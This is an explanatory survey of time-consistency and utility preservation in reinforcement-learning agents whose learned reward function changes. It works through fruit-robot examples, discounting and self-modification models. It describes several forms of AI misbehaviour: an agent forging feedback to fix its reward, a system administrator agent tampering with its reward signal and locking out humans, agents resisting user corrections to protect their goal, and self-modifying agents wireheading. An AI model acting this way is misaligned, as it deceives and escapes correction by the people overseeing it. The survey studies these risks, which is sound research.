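# Time-consistency and utility preservation in agents whose reward function may change

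## Agents that go on learning what to value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. In the textbook version, someone writes the reward rule before the agent starts, and the rule stays fixed. This works for chess but for few everyday jobs, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table or a helpful answer. Researchers therefore often have a second program learn the rule from human judgements. In many designs that program goes on learning while the agent works, so the agent's standard of success may change over time.

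Designers want an agent that keeps learning what to value to finish what it starts and to protect its goal from tampering. But an agent that revises its goal may abandon a plan halfway, and one that protects its goal may resist the people trying to teach it. Whether one agent can both finish its plans and protect its goal while it learns depends on how it scores those plans.

### Agents, histories and plans

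Suppose a robot picks fruit for a user who wants either apples or pears. At each time step the robot takes an action, such as moving its arm, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The sequence of actions and observations is its *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every history, so it can include instructions such as "if the user says 'pears', go to the pear tree". A *plan* is a policy that the agent has picked for the remaining steps.

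The robot does not know exactly how the world will respond. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over possible environments, where each environment gives the chances of the next observation for any history and action. A belief and a policy together fix the probability of every complete history. If a *utility function* u gives each complete history h a number, then a policy π has the expected utility

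V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · u(h),

with the sum running over all complete histories. A policy that leads to a history worth 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to one worth 2, has an expected utility of 4.4. The agent picks the policy with the highest figure.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) and *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) both set up their agents in roughly this way. Everitt and Hutter concede that this is an idealisation, since practical agents are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners. They study the ideal because it offers a consistent theory and because they expect more intelligent agents to come closer to it. A theorem about the ideal agent is evidence about a real agent only to the extent that the real agent plans similarly.

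Many utility functions add up rewards over time and *discount* the later ones. Usually, a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, with γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite for an agent that may run for ever, and it makes the agent value current rewards above future ones. They also point out that some common discount functions make an agent change its plans as time passes. A learning agent can also change its plans because its reward function changes.

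### Signal, function, predictor, utility

People use the word "reward" for several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The *reward signal* is a number that the agent receives at one time step. The *reward function* is the rule that produces such numbers from a state or a history. A scenario in Everitt and Hutter shows why the difference matters. An automated system administrator earns reward for keeping a computer network fast and secure. It finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly, discovers that it can raise the reward by changing the variable directly, and starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower the reward again. The rule for judging the network has not changed, but the signal no longer depends on it.

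The *reward predictor* (RP) is a component that learns a reward function from data supplied by people. RP(h | D) is the score it gives to history h after training on data D. For a fixed D, RP is an ordinary reward function, but adding data changes that function. Engineers who train language models usually call this component a reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a successor to the 2018 report, distinguishes the *implemented* reward function, which actually runs, from the *intended* one, which the user has in mind. Training the predictor is an attempt to bring the implemented function closer to the intended one.

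Last comes the *utility function*, which scores whole histories and which the agent's plans maximise. Designers can build it from the other ingredients in more than one way. One agent might add up the signals it will receive. Another might simulate future histories and score each with the reward function it has now. Offer both of them a replacement reward function that returns the maximum for everything. The first agent gains by accepting, since its future signals go up. The second gains nothing from the higher numbers, because its present function does the scoring. Yet the first agent may still protect its *utility* function: Everitt and Hutter note that such an agent can have a reason to go on maximising signals while having none to keep the reward function that generates them. So the question of what an agent protects has no answer until someone says which of these objects is meant. (Usage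 varies, too. The "reward function" of Armstrong and colleagues scores complete histories, which makes it closer to a utility function.)

### The learning loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the true score. Their system ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
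2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour, and a person marks the better clip in each pair.
3. The system retrains the predictor on all the comparisons collected so far.

The retrained predictor goes back into the first process, so a changed function scores the next round of behaviour. When new data d are added to the old data D, RP(h | D, d) replaces RP(h | D), and the same history h may get a different score.

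Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the data first, training the predictor once and freezing it, but the results were poor. The early clips showed only early behaviour, so the predictor captured only part of the true reward. On the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. *PrefPI* (2026) gives much the same reason for retraining reward models at every iteration: a model trained only on the first policy's behaviour can become unreliable once optimisation leads to behaviour far from it. This is a practical argument against finishing the learning before the agent starts, even though that would be simpler.

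Developers of language models rely on the same loop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training from human feedback in production as ongoing, with repeated updates to preference data and reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the LLaMA series among the systems that have used an iterative version of this training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the loop formally. The current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a preference label is added to a growing dataset, the reward model is trained on the whole dataset, and the policy is then trained against the new reward model.

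The designer decides how often the predictor changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares an offline version that fits the reward model once, a periodic version that refits it every 400 batches, and an online version that adjusts it after every batch of 64 prompts. The best method adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to the online version and uses it to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. A larger model simulated the human choices, so the reduction in labels with real people is not yet known, but a similar reduction would give developers a strong reason to let the predictor change more often.

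None of this creates a conflict by itself. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, each answer is scored separately, and the training objective does not reward plans that extend past the next update. A conflict can arise when an agent works for a long time, its predictor learns during that time, and its plans reach past the next retraining. Armstrong and colleagues call this a "one life" approach. They warn that the agent then has an incentive to change what people tell the predictor, since doing so can raise its score.

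### What people supply

Three kinds of data are most common. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task or guides the robot through it. In a *comparison*, the person picks the better of two behaviours. In a *correction*, the person alters what the agent is doing, for example by pushing a robot's arm off its path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that treat such pushes as evidence about the person's hidden reward function and immediately update their estimate of it. The paper adds a variant in which the person rearranges the scene without touching the robot.

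Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a common form for all of these. Whatever the person does, they have chosen one option from a set, and the choice is evidence about the reward function r. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown; a comparison is a choice between two. If option c leads to behaviour with reward r(c), the model says that the person picks it with probability

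P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over the options c′ and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each candidate r.

Suppose the fruit robot's predictor gives probability 0.6 to "the user wants apples", and the user pushes its arm from a pear to an apple. The push can be treated as a choice between two behaviours, which is how *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats corrections. If the wanted fruit is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β is 2, a user who wants apples makes that push with probability 0.88, and a user who wants pears makes it with probability 0.12. The predictor then updates the probability of "apples" from 0.6 to about 0.92, which changes the function used to score the robot's next plan.

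What an agent learns about the reward function depends on the kind of data it receives. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most with five queries of each kind in a small test world, but that comparisons narrowed it down most with unlimited data. In the grid-world experiments of *MAVRL* (2026), demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large regions undetermined. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes overrated places that the agent merely passed through often. Combining types of feedback reduced these errors.

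For an agent that plans ahead, though, it matters more that its own behaviour affects all these kinds of data. People compare clips of its behaviour and correct its movements, and an agent with access to the database could write its own entries.

### Two properties a designer might want

A time-consistent agent later carries out the plans it makes now. An agent without this property may never carry out its plans, or may undo its own work. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a man who keeps making dentist appointments because going seems sensible in the abstract. He cancels each one at the last moment because something else seems more pressing, so he never goes. Everitt and colleagues describe an artificial agent that spends several steps pushing rocks into a goal area, then spends more steps clearing them out after its reward function changes to favour diamonds. Any task with long preparation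 and a late reward is at risk from this. How serious the problem is depends on how much the reward function changes. If successive versions differ only slightly, small adjustments to the plan may be enough.

A utility-preserving agent protects its utility function from alteration by itself or others. Designers worry that hackers, faulty updates or accidents during self-modification could alter it. Everitt and Hutter argue that damage to the utility function is usually worse than damage to a sensor or a motor. A robot with a corrupted goal keeps all its competence and applies it to something else, while a broken robot mostly stops being useful. In simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent avoided creating successors whose reward functions would lead them to act against its own. The paper also argues that such an agent has an incentive to block outside processes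 that would corrupt its reward function.

An honest correction from the user changes the reward function, as a hacker's tampering would. An agent that protects the function it now uses to score plans may therefore have the same reason to avoid the user's corrections as to block a hacker. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between guarding the function from accidents and letting the user change it.

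### The fruit robot in numbers

A small example allows a comparison of designs with the same figures. The user wants either apples or pears. Each fruit of the wanted kind is worth 1, and each of the other kind 0. The predictor gives "apples" a probability of 0.6, so it currently scores an apple at 0.6 and a pear at 0.4. The robot's own belief is that the user would answer "apples" with probability 0.6 and "pears" with probability 0.4. There is no discounting.

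The robot has limited time in the orchard and can begin in one of three ways. It can start picking at once, which gives it time for 10 fruits. It can first ask the user, who answers truthfully, and then it has time for 8. Or it can first write a false entry, "apples", into the feedback data, which leaves time for 9. Whichever way it begins, it can then choose which fruit to pick.

| First move | Fruits picked | New data for the predictor | Score of an apple afterwards | Score of a pear afterwards |
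|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start picking | 10 | None | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ask the user | 8 | The true answer | 1 if "apples", 0 if "pears" | 0 if "apples", 1 if "pears" |
| Write false feedback | 9 | "Apples", whatever the user wants | 1 | 0 |

The predictor treats a forged entry exactly like a genuine one. The forgery has no effect on what the user wants.

Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a career goal. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", then choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. Unlike the child, the fruit robot can also skip the question or forge the answer. If the predictor it has now scores the fruit, the robot does best to start picking at once, because 10 apples score 6 and no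 choice of 8 or 9 fruits scores more than 5.4. Another first move may be best if the scores come from the predictor it will have after the new data, or from the one it would have had if a fixed policy had gathered the data.

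## How to test an agent's plans for time-consistency

Testing an agent for time-consistency requires comparing the whole plan it made at the start, including its instructions for cases that never came up, with the plans it would make later. Watching its behaviour is not enough, because a robot that sets out for apples and comes back with pears may have dropped its plan, or it may have planned from the start to take pears if there were no apples.

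### The test

Let x be the history so far, and let u(h; x) be the score that the agent's utility function gives to a complete history h once the agent has reached x. The formula for expected utility then becomes

V(π | x) = Σ P(h | x, π) · u(h; x),

where the sum now covers only the complete histories that begin with x. Let π* be the best plan, and take any longer history y that π* can reach from x, meaning that P(y | x, π*) is above zero. The plan is time-consistent if, for every such y and every rival plan σ,

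V(π* | y) ≥ V(σ | y).

Both sides use u(h; y), the utility function that the agent will have at y. The agent itself is time-consistent if all its optimal plans meet this condition. That gives a test in four steps:

1. Compute the best plan at the present history, using the present utility function.
2. List the later histories that this plan reaches with positive probability.
3. At each of them, update the belief on everything observed so far, switch to the utility function that the agent will have there, and compute the best plan for the remaining steps.
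4. Score the old plan and the new one with that later utility function. If the new one scores higher anywhere, the agent fails.

The last step compares scores rather than actions because two plans can be equally good, and switching between them is not inconsistent. For an agent that learns its reward function, the third step also requires knowing how new data will change that function.

The fruit robot presently scores an apple at 0.6 and a pear at 0.4, and it has time to pick 10 fruits. Suppose the apple tree is bare with probability 0.3, and the robot can check without losing picking time. Its best plan is to check, then pick apples if there are any and pears if not. The expected reward is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. If the robot finds apples, keeping to the plan gives 6 and switching to pears gives 4. If it finds a bare tree, keeping to the plan gives 4 and trying to pick apples gives 0.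 The plan is still optimal in both cases, so the robot passes, even though it may pick pears after expecting apples.

Lattimore and Hutter use a stricter definition. They call a way of discounting time-consistent only if, in every possible environment, an agent's plans made at any two times agree at every later history, including those it would never reach. Time-consistency is therefore a property of a design rather than of one agent in one situation. A single failure shows that a design is inconsistent. Passing in a few environments shows much less, because none of them may have offered a choice on which the earlier and later utility functions disagree, so a general guarantee requires a proof.

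### Why a fixed utility function passes

There is such a proof for agents with a Bayesian belief and one fixed utility function over whole histories. It uses the law of total expectation: an overall average equals the averages within each case, weighted by the probability of each case. With a fixed utility function, u(h; x) is simply u(h), so for the histories y at any later step

V(π | x) = Σ P(y | x, π) · V(π | y).

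Suppose that π* is optimal at x, but that at one reachable history, y₀, some other plan σ scores higher. Build a new plan ρ that copies π* everywhere except after y₀, where it follows σ. Until then ρ and π* act alike, so they reach each y with the same probability, and their scores at x differ in one term only:

V(ρ | x) − V(π* | x) = P(y₀ | x, π*) · [V(σ | y₀) − V(π* | y₀)].

Both factors on the right are positive, so ρ scores higher than π* at x, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal there. For example, if y₀ has probability 0.3 and σ would do better than π* there by 2, then ρ scores 0.6 higher than π* at x, and the agent would have included the improvement from the beginning.

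The argument requires the agent to update its belief by conditioning on what it observes, to be able to choose any policy (including the spliced one), and to score with the same u throughout. The function u doesn't have to be a sum of rewards, and it can depend on the past in complicated ways. It can also be a terrible description of what the user wants, since an agent with a fixed but badly wrong goal is still time-consistent.

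In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond published a result in roughly the opposite direction. According to his abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, behaviour must maximise expected utility if it is continuous and meets two conditions. The behaviour must be consistent in every part of a decision tree that remains after some moves, and the agent's choice among consequences must not depend on the tree's structure. This makes it hard to stay consistent while giving up on a stable utility function altogether.

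### New facts and new scores

In another version of the story, the robot checks the apple tree and finds plenty of apples, but its scores have meanwhile swapped to 0.4 for an apple and 0.6 for a pear, as might happen after someone retrains its predictor. Following the plan and picking apples now gives a score of 4, while picking pears would give 6. The robot therefore fails the test by 2, although the facts turned out as well as they could have.

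A tester can find out what caused a change of plan by repeating the third step with the new belief and the *old* utility function. By the proof above, the old plan will always be at least as good as any other, so new facts alone never give the agent a reason to depart from it. Any real gain from switching must come from the change in the utility function. One observation can change both the belief and the utility function. If the user says "pears", the agent learns a fact that the plan could have provided for, and the function that scores the fruit may also change.

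The difference also affects the value of information. Without checking, the robot would go straight to the apple tree and expect 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so checking adds 1.2 to its expected score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes I. J. Good's (1967) proof that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. Good assumed that the agent updates by conditioning, and his reasoning also relies on the later choice serving the present utility function. If checking the tree always swapped the two scores, the robot would pick pears whatever it saw. By its present scores, that is worth only 4, which is less than the 4.2 it expects without checking.

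### When discounting causes a reversal

Economists studied this problem long before reward predictors were a concern. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over time and may reconsider the plan at any point. He found that the person will generally not follow the plan that is best today, even if everything turns out as expected.

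The cause is how people discount future pleasures. Strotz noted that the weight of a future pleasure can depend on its calendar date or on its distance from the present. His example was drinking champagne on 26 September. As the day approaches, the weight he gives the champagne stays the same if the date matters because it is his birthday, but rises if he was discounting the champagne for being far away.

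Lattimore and Hutter found exactly which discount functions are safe. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. At step k it maximises the expected value of Σ d(k, t) · r(t), summed from t = k onwards. The discounting is time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

For the agent's plans to be time-consistent, the ratio between any two of the remaining weights has to stay the same as time passes, though all the weights may grow or shrink by a common factor. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between the weights on two dates changes, the agent can be offered a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other, with sizes that leave it almost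 indifferent at first, and the change in the ratio will reverse its choice.

Suppose an agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days. This is a simple case of *hyperbolic* discounting, which economists often use to describe how people behave. The agent can choose between a reward of 10 on a given day and a reward of 15 the day after.

| Days until the 10 is due | Score of the 10 | Score of the 15 | Preferred reward |
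|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

Ten days ahead, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 15, but when the day comes, it takes the reward of 10. The rewards haven't changed, but the weight of the earlier date relative to the later one has grown from 12/11 to 2. The agent switches once this ratio exceeds 1.5, the ratio between the two rewards. Similarly, in experiments that Lattimore and Hutter cite, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse this preference when the $100 is available at once.

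With geometric discounting, where each extra day multiplies the weight by γ, the ratio between neighbouring days' weights is always 1/γ. However far away the rewards are, an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers the 15 and an agent with γ = 0.6 prefers the 10. The second agent is very impatient, but its preferences are consistent over time.

Strotz had already shown that if weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Lattimore and Hutter's condition allows other kinds if the weights depend on calendar dates. For example, an agent meets this condition if it counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final date. An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead does not, because the last date it considers gets later with every step.

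An agent with that last design can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that gives equal weight to rewards at the present step and the next one, and ignores all later rewards. At each step t it can either wait or collect a single reward of t/(t + 1), which ends its chances of earning more. At step 1 it could collect 1/2, but it waits because it could collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it waits again because it could collect 3/4 at step 3. It keeps waiting in this way and never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at step 3.

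Everitt and Hutter's example of a man who never gets to the dentist is similar. Suppose the visit is worth −6 to him on the day and +10 the day after, and he discounts by 1/(1 + delay in days). A visit two days from now scores −6/3 + 10/4 = 0.5, so he books it. On the morning of the appointment, the visit scores −6 + 10/2 = −1, so he cancels and books another for two days later. Each day he acts correctly by his own calculation, but he never gets his toothache treated.

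### What an inconsistent agent can do about it

Another example from Lattimore and Hutter can be used to compare the main responses. At step 1 an agent can stop and receive 4, or go on and receive 1. If it goes on, then at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and receive 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

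| Course of action | Rewards | Score at step 1 | Score of what remains at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Go on, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A *naive* planner assumes that it will stick to whatever it decides now. It goes on, expecting a score of 9. At step 2 it changes its mind and takes the 3, which leaves it with 5 by its original weights. Strotz called people who plan like this "spendthrifts". An agent behaves this way whenever it wrongly believes it is time-consistent.

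A *sophisticated* planner predicts what it will do later and takes that as given. It predicts that continuing would lead to 5, so it stops and gets 8. Strotz described this as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow, and Robert Pollak (1968) developed the contrast between naive and sophisticated planners. For agents that learn their reward function, the corresponding terms are *TI-ignoring* and *TI-considering*, respectively (TI stands for time-inconsistency).

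An agent can also use *commitment*, which means arranging matters at step 1 so that it cannot take the 3 at step 2, or would lose by taking it. The agent then gets the full 9 instead of the 8 it could get otherwise, so commitment is worth up to 1 to it. The man with toothache could pay the dentist a deposit of 2, which he loses if he cancels. On the morning of the visit, cancelling would cost him 2 and bring at most the 0.5 he expects from a new appointment, a total of −1.5, against −1 for going, so he goes. Strotz thought that Christmas savings clubs with poor returns made sense for this reason, and he said he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people do not commit themselves more often because they are unsure whether their tastes or opportunities will change, and want to keep their options open.

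Finally, a *resolute* planner goes on at step 1 and waits at step 2 because that was the plan. It also gets 9, without a deposit or lock. Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz, however, held that it is not rational to follow a plan just because it used to be the best one. A defender can reply that agents who follow Strotz's advice end up with 8 or 5 when 9 was available. But that 9 is scored by the weights of step 1. By the weights of step 2, the resolute agent takes 6 when it could have 9, so the reply persuades only those who think the earlier weights should still count.

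A programmer can produce resolute behaviour fairly easily by having the agent compute a plan once and then follow it without recomputing. This may do little harm when a reversal comes only from an odd discount function. But an agent that is supposed to learn what people want would then ignore what it had learned, unless its first plan already made use of it.

### How sophisticated planning works, and where it falls short

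Lattimore and Hutter turn sophisticated planning into a game with one player for each time step. The player at step k chooses only the action for that step, and its payoff is the whole sequence of rewards, weighted by d(k, t). A solution is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a policy in which no player can gain, at any history, by changing only its own action. If the game has a last step, one can find the solution by backward induction, working out the last player's best action, then the best action of the player before it, and so on back to the first.

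An agent that runs forever has no last step to start from. Economists including Pollak and, later, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) had studied such plans in special cases with continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a solution also exists in discrete time if there are finitely many actions and observations and the expected value of the far future approaches zero. They cut the game off at later and later steps, solve each shortened game, and show that a subsequence of these solutions converges to a policy that solves the full game.

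There may be more than one solution, however. The earlier agent, which looks only two steps ahead and keeps putting off its reward, has two solutions, collecting at odd steps or collecting at even steps. It should wait if it expects to collect at the next step, and collect now if it expects to wait at the next step, because waiting twice would bring nothing within its window. The odd solution brings 1/2 at step 1 and the even one brings 2/3 at step 2. Here the player at step 1 can choose the even solution by waiting, but Lattimore and Hutter know of no general way to choose between solutions. They see this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

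An ordinary planner with different weights cannot always reproduce sophisticated planning. Strotz argued that, in continuous time, a sophisticated planner behaves as if it discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which its true weights are currently falling. For weights of 1/(1 + delay), that means a daily factor of about 0.37, which is extremely impatient. Lattimore and Hutter show that when time comes in steps, replacing the weights does not always work. They describe a case in which chance leads to one of two slightly different problems, and no single set of weights would make an ordinary planner act as the sophisticated one does.

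In a 1976 paper summarised on the University of Warwick page, Hammond calls behaviour "incoherent" if, among other things, it does not correspond to any preference relation. He found that, under certain assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices are coherent only if they coincide, so foresight does not restore a stable set of preferences when they differ.

The first step of the test has to compute the best of *all* plans, whether or not the agent would stick to it. A sophisticated agent carries out the plans it settles on, so a test that only checked whether it kept its plans would call it consistent. But at step 1 of the three-step example, the best plan was to go on and then wait, and the sophisticated agent rejected that plan only because it knew it would not follow it. It therefore fails the test, as the naive agent does. It copes with its inconsistency, but in the example doing so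 leaves it 1 worse off.

### What inconsistency costs

Others can exploit a time-inconsistent agent. Suppose an agent weights rewards by 1/(1 + delay in days) and is due to receive 10 in ten days. A trader offers to replace this with 15 in eleven days, for a fee of 0.3 now. The agent accepts, since the exchange raises its score from 0.91 to 1.25 before the fee. Ten days later, the trader offers 10 immediately in exchange for the 15 due the next day, for a fee of 2. The agent accepts again, because 8 now is worth more to it than 15 tomorrow, which it values at 7.5. It ends up with the 10 it was already due, less 2.3 in fees. Economists and philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. A sophisticated agent would have foreseen the second trade and refused the first.

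*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines cases in which an agent's tastes change but its plan does not, and finds that such cases can reduce the danger of Dutch books. Pollak had already found one example, in which naive and sophisticated planners with logarithmic utility save the same amounts.

The loss is also small when the utility function changes little. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for naive agents whose discount weights drift. The change between two sets of weights is the sum of their absolute differences over all remaining dates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's loss by its original weights is at most the sum of the step-by-step changes, plus the overall change from the first weights to the last, plus an arbitrarily small error. Rounding errors in a consistent discount function are therefore harmless, and so is ignoring rewards beyond some very distant date.

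A similar bound holds for any utility function. Suppose that the new function u′ never differs from the old function u by more than δ on any complete history. Let π* be the best plan under u and σ the best plan under u′. Write V for expected utility under u and V′ for expected utility under u′. Then

V(σ) ≥ V′(σ) − δ ≥ V′(π*) − δ ≥ V(π*) − 2δ,

so switching to σ costs at most 2δ by the old standard. If π* was ahead of every rival by more than 2δ, the agent will not switch at all. Say that the fruit robot has to choose one tree, and that its scores move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45. The value of 10 fruits changes by 0.5 at most. Apples were ahead by 2, which is more than twice that, so the robot still picks apples.

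Small changes can add up, though. By the same reasoning, n changes of size δ could cause a loss of up to 2nδ. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment where the loss is close to this maximum. The weights differ by only 0.01 from one step to the next, but over 100 steps the agent loses nearly all the reward it could have had. Everitt and Hutter suggest that minor adjustments may be enough when successive reward functions are similar. This is reasonable for a few updates, but less reassuring for an agent whose reward function changes after every batch of feedback for months.

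How much harm time-inconsistency does also depends on the environment. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them inconsistent in the same way as the agent that waits for ever. Yet Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting one more move.

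These bounds all measure loss by the agent's initial utility function, and it is not obvious that this is the right standard. Strotz compared a person at different times to brothers who each want to divide an estate differently, and he doubted that there was a neutral way to rank their wishes. Some losses are clear without such a ranking. The agent that waits forever ends up with nothing, whichever weights are used, and the trader's victim has paid for what it already had. But when an agent drops a plan because it now has a better idea of what the user wants, the user may be glad that it did. The user then loses the work that went into the old plan and any chance to have spent that time on the new one.

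## How to test whether an agent protects its utility function

An agent that foresees itself abandoning its current plan has a reason to prevent this, most directly by keeping its utility function unchanged. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent would tend to preserve its utility function. Whether a particular agent does depends on how it plans, and one can test this by offering to change its utility function.

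### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro argued that an agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal. If its goal changes, its later actions will serve the new goal and usually do less for the present one, so the agent avoids the change. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes that Omohundro expected agents to preserve their utility functions and to stop other agents from corrupting them. Omohundro called this a "drive", which *Instrumental succession* explains as a tendency, not a conscious motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later built similar ideas into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as survival and keeping one's goals, help with so many final goals that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them.

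Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal, that it foresees that a new goal would change its actions, and that the change brings no benefit that outweighs the loss. He gave no mathematics, so it was hard to see how much the argument depended on each assumption.

Hibbard gave a mathematical version. His agents choose the action with the highest expected discounted utility, assuming they will keep choosing the best actions by the same utility function. He concluded that, "under some usual assumptions", such agents will not choose to modify their utility functions when given the chance. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) interpret his Proposition 4 as showing only that some optimal policy makes no modifications. They say this result relies on the agent modifying itself only when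 it strictly gains by doing so.

### Offering the agent a change

A utility-preserving agent has a reason to keep its utility function from being altered, and the test is to put a price on that reason:

1. Pick a replacement function u′ whose best plan scores lower by the present function u than u's own best plan does.
2. Give the agent two options, keeping u or accepting u′, which are otherwise the same.
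3. Work out the value of each option by the agent's own way of scoring plans.
4. Subtract the value of accepting from the value of keeping. If the result is positive, it is the most that the agent would pay to avoid the change. If it is zero, the agent is indifferent, and if it is negative, the agent would pay to have the change.

A tester should repeat the test with several replacements, and also with changes that someone else will make unless the agent gives something up to block them. The first step rules out uninformative offers. For example, if the replacement u′ only doubles every score, the agent will behave exactly as before, so even a very protective agent has no reason to refuse it.

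Suppose the fruit robot does not learn and still scores an apple at 0.6 and a pear at 0.4, and someone offers to swap the two scores. A robot that foresees the consequences will expect to pick 10 pears after the swap. By its present scores, they are worth 4, while 10 apples are worth 6, so it would give up as much as 2 to avoid the swap. It would spend the time it takes to pick three fruits on blocking the swap, since the remaining 7 apples are worth 4.2, but not the time it takes to pick four, since 6 apples are worth 3.6. If the robot instead assumes it will pick apples whatever its scores are, it expects 6 either way and won't spend any time blocking the swap.

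The sacrifice required to protect the utility function matters because an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. He criticizes informal discussions for moving from "it would be valuable for the agent to have this" to "the agent will probably go after it". A robot that would gain 2 from keeping its utility function will let it go if protecting it means giving up 3.

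### A model of agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the agent's choice of its own future explicit. In their model every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, as when the robot moves its arm. The other part sets what the agent will be at the next step:

a(t) = (world action, u(t+1)).

The agent's utility function at step t is u(t), and the agent keeps it by choosing u(t+1) = u(t). In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. The two versions are closely related because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action follows that policy.

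The model exaggerates what real agents could do, since it allows any modification at any time. This makes a positive result stronger, because an agent that would refrain even here would also refrain with fewer opportunities. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A standard learning algorithm changes which action it takes in a given state, but a single fixed policy over whole histories already describes these changes. The model also assumes that utility functions and beliefs respond only to world actions and observations, not to the record of modifications.

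Everitt, Filan and colleagues then compare three ways of scoring the future. Write h(k) for the history up to step k, and let the agent at step t consider a policy π. A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^(k−t) · u(k+1)(h(k)),

which scores each later step with the utility function that the agent will have chosen by then. *Ignorant* and *realistic* agents both maximise the expected value of

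Σ γ^(k−t) · u(t)(h(k)),

which scores every step with the present function. They differ in the probabilities behind the expectation. The ignorant agent assumes that π will choose all its later actions, even after a modification has replaced π. The realistic agent assumes that whatever policy is in force at each step will choose the action for that step.

**Hedonistic agents modify themselves.** In this model utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can score more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. It is always optimal for the agent to install a function that returns 1 for everything, because this achieves the maximum score. This holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later actions. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that changes its own utility function. It sends the command and loses all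 interest in chess. Such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, or it might not mind being shut down. The paper leaves open what determines which of these happens.

**Ignorant agents may modify themselves.** An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that act on the world in the same way but make different modifications to the agent, because neither its scores nor its predictions of its own actions depend on the modification. So it may modify itself at any moment without expecting to lose anything, and the new policy can be arbitrarily bad. The paper also counts accidental modifications, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by running into a rock. An ignorant rover plans its route without considering how the damage would affect its later decisions.

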